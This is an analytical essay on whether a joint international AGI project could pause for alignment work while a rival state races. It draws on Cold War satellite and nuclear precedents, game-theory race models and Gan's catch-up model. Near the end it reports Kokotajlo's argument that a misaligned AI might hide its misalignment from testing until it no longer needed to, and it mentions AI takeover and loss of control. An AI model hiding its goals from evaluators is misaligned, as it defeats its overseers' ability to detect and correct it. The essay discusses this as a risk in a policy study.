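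Intersputnik grew to 14 members by Downing's count in 1984, and Downing found its prices much lower than Intelsat's. In 1981, the first ten minutes of a television channel cost 990 gold francs (an international accounting unit) on Intersputnik and 2,500 on Intelsat. The Soviet Union kept prices low partly by paying for the satellites itself. Countries could use Intersputnik without leaving Intelsat, as Algeria and Iraq did; the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* lists both as Intelsat members.

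Intelsat therefore lost little business directly from the Soviet refusal. Votes followed expected use, so the 0.5% voting share that the Soviet Union turned down is a rough measure of the loss. The United States failed to prevent a separate Soviet system, but it got most of what it had wanted. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, according to Forethought. It faced serious competition only later, from national and regional satellite systems and then from fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

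The two networks even worked together. When Washington and Moscow improved the hotline between their leaders in the early 1970s, they agreed to run it through both Intelsat and Soviet satellites. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, from a 1989 publication for a US Senate committee, describes a memorandum the Soviet Union signed in 1985 on using more of Intelsat's services as a non-member. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991, a few months before the country broke up. Intersputnik still exists, and its website lists 25 member countries.

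### Which case is AGI more like?

Both cases suggest that a major power left out of a project can often build the technology alone. The Soviet Union did so even though the United States had tried to corner the world's high-grade uranium. China's position today is similar in some ways. It has the researchers and money for frontier AI but has trouble getting advanced chips, which may be harder to replace than foreign uranium was. But AI research is much more public than bomb design was in the 1940s, and private companies throughout the world work on it. It is safest for members not to assume that a shortage will delay a rival for as long as their own experts expect.

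The two cases differ most in the danger to members, and in this respect AGI is much closer to the bomb. Intersputnik was small and late, and although it could take a few customers from Intelsat, it could not destroy a member's satellites or make them less useful. An AGI project could safely ignore a rival that was far behind only if what the rival eventually built would be harmless. The first Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, when the United States had more than 100, and it still ended the American monopoly.

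AGI could be worse than the bomb in this respect. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after any attack, more weapons add little, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would level off in the same way. A state can also keep a bomb for decades without using it, but if alignment is hard, an AGI could cause a disaster soon after its makers switched it on, even if they meant no harm. A project would then have to worry about friendly holdouts as well as hostile ones. If alignment is easy, a rival's AGI would be less likely to cause an accident but would still be a military threat.

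Forethought accepts that AGI has far more military importance than satellites did, and suggests keeping the membership small, perhaps limited to close American allies. This would ease concerns about trust between members and make it easier to share secrets within the project, but it would not address the concern about a rival, because China would be left outside. Intelsat is good evidence that the United States can share control of an important technology with its allies, but poor evidence that such a project can pause while a rival keeps building.

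Intelsat's sponsors kept building satellites, which did no harm, and each new one made membership more attractive. The United States kept building bombs during the Baruch Plan talks, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to doubt the offer but protected the United States when the talks failed. A joint AGI project that paused for years of alignment research would be more exposed than the United States was in 1946, because it would give up the progress that kept it ahead. If its founders instead kept building while asking outsiders to stop, they would repeat the Baruch Plan's order of steps, and a government in China's position could object as *Pravda* did to the plan for continued American bomb production.

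The Soviet Union joined Intelsat only after 27 years. A permanent agreement in 1973 improved the terms by limiting the United States to 40% of the votes and making separate systems more acceptable, but the Soviet Union stayed out for another 18 years. An AGI project could not wait that long for a rival that was close behind. The hotline is a more practical precedent, because the American and Soviet governments agreed on it within a few years of becoming competitors in satellites. China and the United States might likewise maintain a channel for reporting AI incidents long before either accepted limits on what it could build.

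## Would a state outside the project choose to race?

A government outside a joint AGI project would have to weigh the danger that building its own AGI would ruin everyone, itself included, against the danger of letting a rival win. The Soviet Union did not face this tradeoff when it built its first bomb.

Researchers have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In most of their models, a state races if it fears a rival's victory about as much as it fears losing control of AI. The models differ on whether a state that fears losing control much more would still race.

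### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

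A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, then with n teams:

risk of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win by skill and so has less reason to protect a victory. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero.

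If both teams could see each other's capability, the risk would rise from 50% to 67%, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A team with a long lead can be careful, but on average this does not make up for the extra risk in close races.

Extra teams nearly always add risk in this model. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

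Two simplifications limit what we can learn from the model about a holdout. It treats extinction as no worse for a team than victory by its worst enemy. It also has teams choose their precautions once, so they cannot adjust them in response to what other teams do.

### When the front-runner pauses and the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be far worse than defeat. Two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on four quantities:

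- the capability gap, which sets each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1 and leaves the loser with 1 − W;
- the cost of losing control, C, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, which makes a lead or a burst of speed count for less.

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which both states lose C. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. Pausing here means taking full precautions, which slows a state down but leaves it some chance of winning. A state that pauses and wins causes no catastrophe.

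Suppose that W is 1, so the loser gets nothing, and that the front-runner has paused. A laggard that also pauses has a 20% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.2. If it races, its chance of winning rises to 40%. It then wins safely with probability 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. Its expected payoff is 0.34 − 0.06C, which is more than 0.2 if C is below about 2.3.

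The front-runner, meanwhile, does better to stay paused than to race back if C is above about 0.9. Between those two values, the only stable outcome is that the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and a joint project would face it with a determined holdout. It is one of four possible "worlds". The table gives the range of C for each, calculated from the model's formulas for W = 1 and the same level of uncertainty.

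| World | Stable outcome | Evenly matched states | Laggard with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.1 | C below 0.9 |
| Subversion | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.1 to 3.7 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 3.7 | Above 2.3 |

Evenly matched states may be able to persuade each other to pause. Talks are less useful with a trailing state that has a 20% chance of winning, because it would race even if it were certain that the front-runner had paused.

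It is hard to say whether a real government's C would be above 2.3. Losing is worth 0 in this example, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. A government that thought extinction ten times as bad as victory was good would pause, while one that saw little difference between extinction and subordination to its rival would race. The choice also depends on how risky the government thinks racing is. If it expected the same gain in its odds at only a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing would be the better choice for any C below 9.

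Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see racing as more dangerous. They cite a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the national safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about whether a holdout would race, because a safety institute does not stop a country's companies from racing.

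In the example, subversion is safer than a race between both states, with a 6% chance of catastrophe rather than 15%. But the paused front-runner keeps a 60% chance of winning, which is plausible only if the pause is short compared with its lead. Gan uses a model of a leader and a follower to address how long the pause could last.

### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way. Tan considers two states, each deciding whether to deploy AGI or let the other deploy first. A catastrophe would ruin both states whichever one deployed, so that harm cancels out when a state compares going first with going second.

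Suppose an AGI costs 10 to develop and has a 50% chance of being aligned. If it is aligned, the first state to deploy it gains 50; otherwise, each state loses 100. A state that deploys first expects 25 − 50 − 10 = −35, while one that lets its rival deploy expects −50, because it shares the risk but not the benefit. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather deploy than let its rival do so. Even if each state stood to lose 1,000, the figures would be −485 and −500, and both would still race.

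Tan calls the range of AGI values in which states race against their own interests the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 20 to 120. If the loss from ruin is raised to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,020, so a greater catastrophe makes such racing more likely.

This conclusion assumes that if the first state waits, the rival will deploy straight away with the same chance of ruin. A paused joint project would not do that. If the project deployed only when alignment was 90% likely, a holdout that waited would expect −10, compared with −35 from deploying. If the loss from ruin were 1,000, waiting would be better by 385. The loss from ruin no longer cancels out of the comparison, so a worse catastrophe gives the holdout more reason to wait.

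Tan's formula for states with different safety standards gives this result, but Tan applies it to the opposite case, in which a state thinks itself more careful than its rival. That state has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", and the premium grows with the harm that ruin would cause. So the model's prediction for a holdout depends on whether its leaders believe that the project is more careful than they are and will stay paused.

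An earlier RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon gives more reason for hope. Tan reports that in this model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes states that have not yet begun to race. If so, setting up a joint project early would help.

### What each side can see

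In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI developers that can change speed at any time and react to each other. The developers are companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. A developer earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does.

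If running ahead of safety research is not very dangerous, both developers race. If it is moderately dangerous, both may race or both may keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other, and either outcome is stable. If it is very dangerous, keeping pace is still stable but permanent racing is not. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a developer that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

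A developer that is behind races until it catches up, even in the cooperative outcome, because the danger comes from the most capable AI and a developer adds none while it is behind. A holdout might therefore race to catch up with a paused project and then slow down. The project would have trouble telling this from an attempt to overtake it.

Secrecy makes breaking a slowdown more tempting. If developers can hide new models, one can speed up while the other keeps to the agreed pace. When safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, a year of hidden racing gives a six-month lead before the other side can respond. If AI is moderately dangerous, the slowdown can hold only if hidden models are detected soon enough. If AI is highly dangerous, it can hold however long detection takes, because the lead is not worth the risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with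 access to unreleased models could shorten the delay in detection.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds each side's suspicion that the other is a type that never stops. Stopping is permanent in this model. If the suspicion is strong, both sides race until disaster, while two rational developers are unlikely to race forever if it is weak. In between, either can happen, and better monitoring can at first do harm because it tempts each side to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Early stopping becomes stable again only once detection is fast.

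These results seem to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information adds risk, but the models differ. Teams in Armstrong's model learn how capable their rivals are and then set their precautions once, while developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch what their rivals do and can match their restraint or their racing. Governments can also react to each other over time, so the newer models are a better guide here. Visibility could still be dangerous late in a race, though. Tan warns that a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe AGI of its own. A joint project that ended its pause openly might provoke this reaction.

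### Is the race a problem of trust?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to hold back too. Their reason is that even the winner may suffer. The race could start a war, the winner could lose control of its system, and whoever did control it could overthrow the country's political order. They think many people mistake the race for a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the other side does.

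In one illustrative set of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even far from perfect verification could be enough. The threshold is this low because a lone racer gets only 2. If it got 9, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

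Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a lone racer would gain less than people expect. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, and a large one is hard to keep. Rivals can steal the leader's model weights, or sabotage or bomb its data centres. If AI systems began improving themselves very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead but would also be more likely to lose control of them.

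They express this by adjusting the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. At first, a lone racer gets 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. They cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because dominance is doubtful. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint.

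On these numbers, racing alone is no worse than mutual restraint, and racing does better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. The argument for restraint needs a lone racer to do worse than it would under mutual restraint. This may well be true, because a lone racer would also run some risk of catastrophe, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract only where both sides race. They also note that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race, so a government should not treat the other side's choice as fixed.

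Role-playing games are a rough check on whether people behave as these models predict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which players ran governments and AI companies. Blocs usually formed along national lines. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which supports the doubts about dominance. But deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. These findings are weaker than evidence about actual governments would be, because they rest on the recollections of three facilitators and the players had no real country at stake.

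### What a joint project changes

A joint project would reduce the number of racers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams for this reason, and hope that joint projects would also reduce enmity. Merging could make an outsider more hostile, but in their model it can still lower the risk of disaster. With μ = 1, the risk is 60% for five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and 50% for two teams with the maximum enmity.

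The project would also be harder to beat than any one of its members, which complicates a holdout's choice. The table shows how high C can be before a holdout stops racing against a paused coalition, using the formulas of Roussel and colleagues and the same uncertainty as before.

| Holdout's chance of winning if it pauses | Chance if it races | W = 1 | W = 0.7 | W = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | Races if C is below 1.1 | Below 0.5 | Never races |
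| 20% | 40% | Below 2.3 | Below 1.3 | Never races |
| 10% | 23% | Below 2.8 | Below 1.6 | Below 0.1 |

A stronger coalition makes a holdout less likely to win but more willing to race, because the holdout has less to lose by taking risks. The winner's advantage over the loser matters more than the coalition's strength. If the loser could expect to keep 70% of the value of a safe win, a holdout would have almost no reason to race, even against a very strong coalition.

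The project could raise or lower W. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack it before it was finished. An alliance of America and its friends would be little more reassuring to them. Katzke and Futerman's case for trust assumes that both sides refrain from building superintelligence, whereas a joint project intends to build it eventually. A holdout would have to trust the project members' plans for AGI as well as their promise to go slowly.

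Promises to share benefits and protect the holdout's independence would lower W if the holdout believed them. In Tan's example, the suicide region disappears if the state that comes second receives about 45% of the prize. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that good outcomes often required agreements protecting each state's autonomy.

The United States would differ from other holdouts because it would be the front-runner if it stayed outside a project led by China or made up of middle powers. If it had an 80% chance of beating a paused project without racing, racing would raise that chance to only about 91%, and the 15% risk of catastrophe would outweigh the gain even if C were zero. By this reasoning, the American government would choose not to race. But treating each country as a single player leaves out the race among American companies.

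The models also leave out third parties. If the United States and China both stayed outside, each would watch the other more closely than it watched the project. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make pausing rational in fewer cases. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model to any number of participants, who can pool compute and data. In the extended model, if the winner takes everything, the suicide region still exists whenever there is any expected damage.

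Finally, two-player models treat the coalition as a single actor. A real project would have members that disagreed about when to stop and governments that changed at elections. Under Intelsat for AGI, for example, China would have to consider whether a later American president might pull the data centres on US soil out of the project and start racing.

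## How far could the project slow down while a holdout races?

If a capable holdout raced, a joint project could slow down only for as long as its lead lasted. Once safety work had used up most of the lead, the project would have to speed up with that work unfinished or let the holdout build the most capable AI. Members who expected to speed up at that point would, from the start, give safety work only as much time as the holdout left them, and the project would then be racing even though they set it up so that nobody would have to.

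The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts this logic, though it concerns rules for American companies rather than a joint project. It proposes that the United States slow its own developers without waiting for China, since it could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Ideally, the government would cap the risk each company may take, and it could relax the cap if China accelerated. The risk Americans accepted would then depend partly on China's pace.

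### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped advancing. This catch-up time is longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, but OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too.

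The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds these estimates into a model of a leader and a follower. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which is close to AGI. A leader at full speed gets through it in 18 months. The follower's progress has two parts:

follower's progress each month = its own research + 10.6% of the gap between it and the leader

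The follower's progress comes partly from its own research, which speeds up as it adds chips and as its AI gets better at helping. The rest comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas. Gan starts the follower six months behind, and at that point diffusion supplies 81% of its progress.

Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it closes 41% of the gap in the first three months, 28% in the next three, then 19% and finally 12%. The formula is:

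catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. With u = 3.9 and δ = 13.3%, the follower catches up in 12 months, twice the lead. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would not slow down as the gap closed, and would catch up in six months.

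The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan chose the speeds of diffusion and research to match the AI Futures Project's estimates that the follower would start six months behind and need a year to catch up. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress really comes from diffusion, but the share would have to be 81% if both estimates were right. In the simplified version, it would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

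Twelve months may be too generous. To fit the estimates, the follower's own research has to run at only 13% of the leader's speed for AI of the same ability. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so a developer would need just 1.7% of the leader's compute to reach 13%. China has about a fifth as much compute as a US-led project would start with, which would give it about 45% of the speed. For a follower at 42%, again six months behind, Gan calculates a catch-up time of 7.6 months. China may get less from its chips than this comparison implies, for example because more of them are serving customers. Still, a range of seven to twelve months seems more reasonable than a full year.

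### Slowing down early or late

The project could slow down instead of stopping completely, and Gan compares several rules for doing so while a follower races.

In the model, danger comes both from using a capable AI and from training a stronger one, and safety research reduces both. Three-quarters of the leader's risk falls in the second half of the rise in capability, and at full speed that half takes about three months. A leader at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of the rise. If a follower is also racing, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80%.

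Two of the rules lower the risk from the leader alone but raise the global risk when a follower is racing. A risk ceiling slows the leader whenever its monthly risk would go above a set level. A delay rule stops the leader from using its newest models for AI research until they are some months old; the AI Futures Project suggests nine months. For the leader alone, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75% to 65% and the delay rule lowers it to 68%. With a racing follower, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97% and the delay rule raises it to 87%.

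The reason is that both rules slow the leader mostly at the end. The ceiling has little effect until AI becomes dangerous, and the delay rule, which makes the leader use an old model, is a serious handicap only once new models are much better. The leader therefore spends a long time close to the finish, at the most dangerous level of capability, while the follower gets closer. In a full-speed race, the follower hasn't reached that level when the leader finishes, and the follower's AI contributes 13 percentage points of the global risk. It contributes 47 points under the ceiling and 36 under the delay rule. The leader stays ahead under both rules, but two developers are at the most dangerous stage instead of one, and the follower has done less safety research.

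A steady cut in research compute does better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. At full speed, the leader uses half its compute to make AI more capable. If it uses 2.5% instead, the takeoff period lasts about 38 months and the global risk falls to 57%. The table gives Gan's results for the main options. The last column drops the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

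| What the leader does | Shortest catch-up time along the way (months) | Global risk if danger ends when the first country finishes | Global risk if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 9.9 | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 0 | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 4.5 | 41% | 86% |
| Spends 2.5% on research and the usual 5% on safety | 2.9 | 57% | 83% |
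| Spends 0.85% on research and 5% on safety | 0 | 72% | 72% |
| Follows the delay rule | 3.9 | 87% | 97% |
| Follows the risk ceiling | 1.5 | 97% | 99% |

Keeping the lead is not enough to make the project safe. A leader that spends 0.85% of its compute on research stays just ahead of the follower for 47 months, but the global risk is 72%, because an unrestrained follower is close behind it for much of that time. The risk also depends on how the leader uses the time. If it paused for 12 months and used all its compute to serve customers, the risk would be 71% instead of 29%.

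Without a foreign rival, the leader could go much more slowly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that companies under a common rule would spend only 0.06% of their compute on research, with a takeoff lasting 69 months and a 6% risk of catastrophe. A joint project with no rival would be in a similar position. If a follower were racing, a leader going that slowly would lose its lead after about 14 months.

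### Is it a mistake to slow down late?

The AI Futures Project prefers slowing late, and objects to steady cuts because most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak. It argues that delay is more valuable later, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment. It also expects a good risk ceiling to change what companies build and deploy, as well as slow them down. A company might choose a safer but less efficient design, or withdraw a model that it caught misbehaving. In the group's worked example, these measures cut the risk from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

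Gan's model holds the productivity of safety research constant, so a month of research adds as much knowledge at the start as it does later, when expert-level AIs could do the work. The model also has the leader follow a fixed rule, whereas the AI Futures Project would let the United States speed up if China came too close. Both simplifications make late delay look worse than it might be.

But the AI Futures Project's figure of 40% is an example, and the group did not simulate how a racing follower would change it. The group also concedes that spending more time at lower capability might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models. A project with a determined holdout would probably be in that situation. Delaying late seems best for a project with no close rival, but a project with a holdout a few months behind should do more of its waiting early. The drawback is that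 it would have to do its alignment research without much help from advanced AI.

### What the figures depend on

Gan's main results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to intervene against the other's. If the follower instead keeps going until it finishes too, a 12-month pause lowers the global risk only from 99% to 94%. The pause gives the leader time to make its own AI safer, but the follower goes on to build equally capable AI with less safety knowledge.

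The risk then depends heavily on the holdout's own safety work. Gan normally assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's speed. If it learned at the same speed, the risk with a 12-month pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety discoveries, the risk would be 47%. A project that could not stop a holdout by finishing first would therefore have a strong reason to publish its safety research. A project that could stop it would avoid this problem, but a holdout would have most reason to fear an AI that could shut down its programme.

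The inputs are illustrative judgments. The AI Futures Project offered the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan presents the results as a scenario, not as estimates of national capabilities or risk. The follower's path is also fixed, so it neither slows down when the leader does nor builds more data centres because it sees a chance to win.

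Gan also tests a slower takeoff of 36 months, keeping the six-month lead and the year to catch up. The leader can still pause for only about 12 months. Even with the best-timed pause, the risk is 49%, compared with 29% in the faster takeoff, and the best time to begin pausing is about 15 months in instead of at the start. So the advice to pause early depends partly on how fast takeoff is. The comparisons between rules are more informative than the exact percentages, but they can also change with the assumption about how the danger ends.

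### If alignment takes six months, a year or three years

Suppose that alignment needs six months of work during which the project does not advance the frontier. If the catch-up time is a year, the project can pause for that long and stay ahead. In the simplified version of Gan's model, it restarts with 31% of its original gap remaining, and the follower would have needed another six months to catch up. If the catch-up time is seven and a half months, the project still restarts ahead, but with only about six weeks to spare, and it could not safely pause again until it had rebuilt its lead.

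If alignment takes 12 months, the follower catches up just as the project finishes, even on the favourable estimate of catch-up time. A small error in that estimate would leave the project behind. Members would also have to agree on the restart before they knew whether the research had succeeded. The 29% risk in Gan's table applies to a 12-month pause that goes exactly to plan.

If alignment needs 36 months, the follower catches up after a year and has the most capable AI for most of the next two years. The project could still win the race. In Gan's model, the follower moves slowly once it is in front because it has nobody to copy. The project restarts in month 36 with much more compute than it had before and finishes first, a little over three and a half months later. But this depends on the follower's own research being as slow as Gan assumes. Under the same equations, a follower that researched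 at 45% of the leader's speed would finish the whole takeoff period in about 30 months, while the project was still paused.

Even if the project eventually won, the holdout would have led for about two years and might have used that time to gain a military or economic advantage.

Most people who take seriously the possibility that alignment is hard expect it to take more than a year. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers could not rely on testing to find every fault. In his view, they would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. He thinks this will probably take more than a year, and that a decade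 might not be enough if only humans did the research. With a vast number of trustworthy, human-level AI researchers, he thinks it could take a few years.

His group's Plan A allows for this. Gan describes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, while Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes roughly ten years of alignment work by AIs at the level of top human experts. By contrast, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses a "Plan C" for a developer with a lead of one to twelve months. Plan C is meant to make good use of limited time and resources, and does not promise a high degree of safety.

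A lead of this size is still worth having. The AI Futures Project thinks a year, used well, would reduce the risk substantially, and Gan's model supports this if finishing first ends the danger. But the case for a joint project was that it could take as long as alignment required, and with a close rival racing it could take about a year at most.

### Would pooling resources widen the lead?

Forethought replies that pooling resources would allow training runs three or ten times larger, putting the project far enough ahead to slow down at the crucial moments. The idea is plausible, since Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models, but adding compute yields diminishing gains in speed.

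Gan's formula relates research compute to the length of the takeoff period. Halving the compute lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22. By the same formula, tripling the compute would shorten the period to about 12.5 months, and multiplying it by ten would shorten it to about 8. The project could therefore gain at most 5.5 months on a rival by the end of the period if it tripled its compute, or 10 months if it had ten times as much. The true gain would be smaller because the rival would copy some of the faster progress, and smaller still if the extra compute went only to larger final training runs and not to experiments.

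Catch-up time also grows more slowly than the gap, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. In the simplified version of the model, doubling the gap in capability lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, and lengthening it to 36 months would take a gap about 30 times as wide. The formula probably overstates the gap needed for 36 months, because a follower that far behind might not be able to use everything it copied. But a project that needed three years would still need a far larger lead than ten times the compute seems likely to provide.

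The project would also have to find the extra compute. Allies could add little at first because they have much less compute than the United States. Merging American companies would help more. Three companies of equal size would give the project three times the research compute of any one of them. Any further increase would need new spending. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends, and doubts that governments would easily agree to spend that much on one project, let alone $10 trillion. Extending the projections in the *Blueprint* for bridge powers to 2030 would put the largest run nearer $40 billion. If those projections are right, rich countries could afford a run ten times larger. Governments could also help by ordering chips years in advance, building power stations and easing planning rules for data centres.

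Bureaucracy could cancel much of the benefit. Forethought lists it among its main worries about an international project, because slow decisions could let competitors catch up and poor ones could lead to an AI takeover. In Gan's model, tripling compute makes research about 73% faster, but bureaucracy would erase that gain if it cut the research done with the same chips by 42%. Nobody has good evidence on how much an AGI project run by nine governments would lose to bureaucracy. A single project might also try fewer ideas than several competing companies would.

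Leaks could do more harm, since whatever the holdout learns from the project counts as diffusion. In the simplified model, doubling the rate of diffusion cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. If pooling doubled both the gap and the rate of diffusion, the catch-up time would be between 10 and 11 months, shorter than without pooling. Theft of the model's weights would be worse, because it could eliminate the lead in a day.

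Whether a joint project would leak more depends on what it replaced. Forethought expects it to be harder to secure than a US government project, because more countries would be involved, but perhaps easier than private companies, which get less help from governments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found a company may be unable to protect its model weights from a determined state without government help. The joint project would have that help, though it would also need to vet staff and protect data centres in several countries.

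Better security could lengthen the lead without larger training runs. Gan calculates that halving diffusion would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. If the leader used the extra months for a longer pause, the global risk would fall from 29% to 18%, again assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic foresees an American lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closes loopholes in its chip controls and cracks down on distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a crackdown. Even a 24-month lead would be a year too short for a three-year alignment effort.

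Security also affects when the project should build its most capable models. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are still far from being able to keep out a foreign government, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after they built it, however large their lead seemed. It suggests that developing AI more slowly while improving security quickly could leave the United States further ahead when the lead mattered most. A joint project that followed this advice would secure its data centres before starting training runs ten times larger.

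## How could members win over or restrain a holdout?

A joint project facing a determined holdout could pause for about a year at most. To get more time, its members would have to extend their lead or persuade the holdout to stop. They could offer rewards, withhold chips and knowledge, impose trade penalties or threaten to disrupt the holdout's programme. Only withholding chips has much of a track record against a major AI power, as the United States has done this to China since 2022. This suggests that it can greatly reduce a country's compute without setting its AI back by years.

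### Rewards for stopping

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would reward non-members that kept to its training limit with access to its AI, a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Those that also refrained from cyberattacks and other aggression against members would be "in good standing" and would get a fair share of any resources that became valuable as well.

The profits would matter more to small countries than to China. Half of the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally between countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of all equity. A country of five million people would get about 0.03%, which is about nine times as much per person as China would get.

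In Tan's model of the race, states kept racing against their own interests unless the runner-up could expect about 45% of the prize. A 0.9% stake is far below that, so nearly all of the offer's value to China would have to come from access to AI and the promise about sovereignty. China might doubt both, because the project's members would decide which countries were in good standing and only members could buy frontier chips. A country that accepted the offer would depend on the project's AI and find it hard to build its own if the members broke their word.

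Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team drafted a halt that would give members access to supervised compute. Members could use AI chips in monitored facilities but could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, anywhere else. In a post about countries that stay outside, the team suggests that members share their computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Richer members would help poorer ones with technical assistance and the cost of monitoring.

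A project could offer a holdout better AI than a halt could, because the project's models would keep improving. But a halt would require less trust, because its members would not be building a superintelligence that might later let them ignore their promises. Neither offer would tempt the United States much, since it already has the best AI and the most chips.

### Withholding chips, expertise and model weights

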